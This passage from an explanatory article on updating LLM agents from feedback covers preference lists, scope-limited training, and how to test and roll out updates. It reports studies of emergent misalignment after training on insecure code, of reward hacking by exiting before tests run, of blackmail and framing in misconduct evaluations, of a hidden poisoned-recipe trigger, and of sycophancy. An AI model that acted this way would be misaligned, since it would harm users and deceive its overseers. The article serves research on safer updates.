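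The larger problem is that the researchers created all 60 failures by planting a fault in a context source. The system never had to consider whether the model had ignored good instructions, or whether the user was mistaken, wanted something unusual or had run out of time. The complaints were also easy enough to spot that a one-line prompt detected them all, whereas dissatisfaction in real chats often goes undetected.

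Even the invoice example involves a model error as well as missing context. One database result showed that this vendor needed a procurement review, and another showed that approval was still pending, so the agent had enough information to see that it should ask. Correcting the limit fixes the advice about similar invoices, but the agent may keep ignoring warnings that its procedures don't mention.

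### Storing preferences outside the weights

For differing values, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* proposes a framework, PRELUDE, and an algorithm, CIPHER, that keeps a written list of what a user seems to want. When the user asks for a summary or an email, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, combines the preferences it recorded for them, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user edits the draft heavily, a language model writes a new description of the preference that best explains the edits. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used.

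The researchers tested this with GPT-4 in the role of the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news. The table gives the total editing over 200 documents, in tokens:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, revised continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
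| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference, supplied in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning one preference and applying it to every document was worse than learning nothing. The preference came from real edits, but the system also applied it to documents it didn't fit.

In this test the simulated user edited only to satisfy a hidden preference, so every edit was about taste. A real person may delete a sentence because it is false, and CIPHER would then record a preference for leaving such sentences out. The user can at least read and correct the list, which they couldn't do with weights. The paper also notes that developers test a model's safety before release, and that further training may invalidate those tests.

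Later work has questioned the use of a simulated user. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no question about whether a draft matches someone's preferences is inherently ambiguous. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of the method with a simulated user and then with 30 people. The simulated user's drafts improved after one edit and then levelled off. With real people, showing the model their past edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of their preferences did bring a significant improvement, but everyone in that group seemed to have only deleted sentences, and the researchers did not trust the result.

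They also warn that people may leave a draft unedited either because it is good or because they can't be bothered to change it. They excluded 16 participants for leaving the first draft untouched. The study was small and left out the search for similar documents, so it provides little evidence about CIPHER itself, but it is a good reason to doubt that gains with simulated users will carry over to people.

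### Keeping a lesson within its scope

*Overgeneralisation* means applying feedback to situations that the person giving it did not have in mind. The pasta recipe that turned vegan for everyone is one example. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, developed a method called C3PO to prevent it. The method turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of training prompts. Suppose the feedback asks for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions:

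- In scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python." GPT-4 lists categories of request to which the feedback might apply, then writes prompts for each.
- Near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" GPT-4 writes these to resemble the first set, but the answers shouldn't change.
- Out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" These come from an existing collection and are the same for all feedback.

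The model answers every prompt, then revises only its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises a combined loss:

loss = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near scope)

L_DPO is the direct preference optimisation loss, with the revised answers preferred. L_SFT is −log P(original answer | prompt), which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the original answer. λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

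The researchers tried 100 pieces of feedback on a small model, Mistral-7B. The first score below measures how much better the new answers followed the feedback where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much the answers changed where it did not apply, so 0 is best. The overall score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Followed in scope | Changed elsewhere | Overall |
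|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Imitating revised answers in scope and original ones elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Instructions overgeneralised too, so giving the model a lesson as an instruction instead of training it into the weights does not by itself stop the model from applying it too widely. Current models are probably much better than the model tested at judging when an instruction applies. The bottom two rows are more informative because they differ only in the terms that protect old behaviour. Adding those terms reduced unwanted changes by more than two thirds and made the model follow the feedback better.

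C3PO relies on GPT-4 to infer the scope of the feedback from a sentence that may be ambiguous. For example, "No library upgrades in release week" doesn't specify whether urgent security fixes are exempt. If GPT-4 writes an in-scope prompt that calls for such a fix, training will teach the agent to withhold it. A maintainer could catch this by reading a dozen of the generated prompts before training starts.

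### Why changes to the weights can spread

Near-scope prompts protect only the behaviour that someone thought to include, and training can change behaviour with no obvious connection to the examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was not caused by training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

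One explanation is that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so training that makes the code more likely also strengthens the malicious character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several competing accounts. Others focus on the intention the data implies or on properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so researchers can't yet test them against one another.

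The size of the effect is also disputed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to undo most of the damage. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggested.

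A maintainer's rejections differ greatly from a dataset of sabotaged code, so most updates from feedback are probably much less risky than training on such code. But Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular tastes had no such effect. It therefore seems safer to store an odd preference in a user profile than to train it into the weights.

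The other finding is that when a model can earn rewards by cheating, the damage can extend beyond the cheating itself. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail and a trick such as exiting before the tests ran would pass. Models that learned to cheat also did worse on tests of broader misconduct, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Cursor's coding model found milder tricks of this kind when it learned from users' reactions. The behavior that spreads is sometimes silly rather than harmful, as with the goblins in ChatGPT.

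### Stating the reason during training

The educational version of the insecure-code experiment kept the code the same but changed the reason for writing it. In *inoculation prompting*, developers deliberately make a similar change by adding to the training prompts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. They remove the instruction when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated inoculation prompting by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they trained a model on insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still learned to write the code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, trained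 models on programs that cheated on their tests. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the models mostly wrote proper solutions afterwards.

Under the proposed mechanism, training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the answer likely. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.05 normally and 0.9 when instructed to. The training loss, −log P(answer | prompt), is about 3.0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Because the loss is already low with the instruction, training on that prompt should do little to make Spanish more likely in general.

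The same idea might help with rejections. If a developer trains a model on closures from a release freeze, and the prompts contain only the proposed code, the model learns to propose fewer upgrades. If the prompts also say that the project is frozen until Friday, a model that already holds back upgrades during a freeze learns little from the closures. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies trained a model on human rejections.

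It would also depend on giving the right reason. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention that the code contained errors, and it did not prevent misalignment. A false reason could also hide valid criticism from the model, for example if closures were blamed on a freeze when faulty patches had caused them.

Inoculation has other limits:

- The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Wichers and colleagues also found that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training could weaken it.
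- The reason has to be present during the training it is meant to affect. Jose and Stastny confirmed that a prompt approving of cheating prevented the wider misconduct. They then tried teaching the same attitude beforehand, with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model expressed approval of cheating when asked, but became more misaligned than models that had seen no documents.
- Results vary. Jose and Stastny mention another replication from 2026 that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.
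- The behaviour may return. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt also misbehaved under innocent ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives more of the suppressed behaviour when the model represents it internally as similar to the training prompt.

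### Checking an update

An update should be tested on cases that were not used to make it, including some outside its intended scope. If the lesson is to postpone library upgrades during freezes, the tests should include a library upgrade in an ordinary week, a security fix during a freeze, and a task unrelated to libraries.

Domingues and colleagues offer a more thorough design for testing changes to the weights. They give the same prompts to the model before and after training, leaving out any prompt on the subject of the training data. In most cases they also train a control model on the same requests with harmless answers, which shows how much of the change comes from the subject or format alone. They also measure ability, coherence and refusals, because a damaged model can look like a malicious one. Their 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and models with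 almost the same overall rate of misalignment had quite different faults.

Testing only with unrelated prompts can miss misalignment, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip. The tests should include prompts on other subjects that share words, formats or settings with the training examples. For the upgrade agent, that might mean asking for a new feature in the repository where the closures happened.

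Developers should also know how they would undo an update. They can delete an instruction or a profile entry, and they can restore old weights if they kept a copy. Retraining the model to reverse the update is less reliable. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a model that had learned from insecure code on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it almost always passed the standard tests. But it still misbehaved 0.41% of the time when prompted to answer in the form of code, ten times the rate without that prompt. C3PO may make updates easier to undo, because it stores each lesson in a small set of add-on weights. When Stephan and colleagues added two such sets together, for ten pairs of lessons, the model followed both lessons about as well as it had followed each alone. A developer could presumably remove one lesson and keep the other.

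An update that is easy to undo also needs less evidence. With the invented losses used earlier (10 for a wrong update, 4 for a missed one), the threshold for updating was 71%. If someone can delete a mistaken note within a day, the loss from a wrong update might be 2. The threshold then falls to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. A developer with a plausible but unproven diagnosis could reasonably add a note based on it but not train the model on it.

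Staged release, in which a few users get the update first, catches problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is poor at catching rare ones. Suppose 1% of conversations (an invented figure) contain a cue that triggers bad behaviour, and the model misbehaves in 0.41% of those. A trial with 10,000 conversations would have about a two in three chance of containing no bad answers. A thousand test prompts that all contain the cue would have less than a 2% chance of missing the problem.

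The trial also has to measure something other than approval, because approval misled OpenAI about the flattering version of GPT-4o. For the upgrade agent, the first stage could be a few repositories whose maintainers agree to explain every rejection, and it should last long enough to include both a freeze and an ordinary week. The developer should decide beforehand which results would make them withdraw the update, because afterwards they will be tempted to blame any rise in rejections on the freeze.
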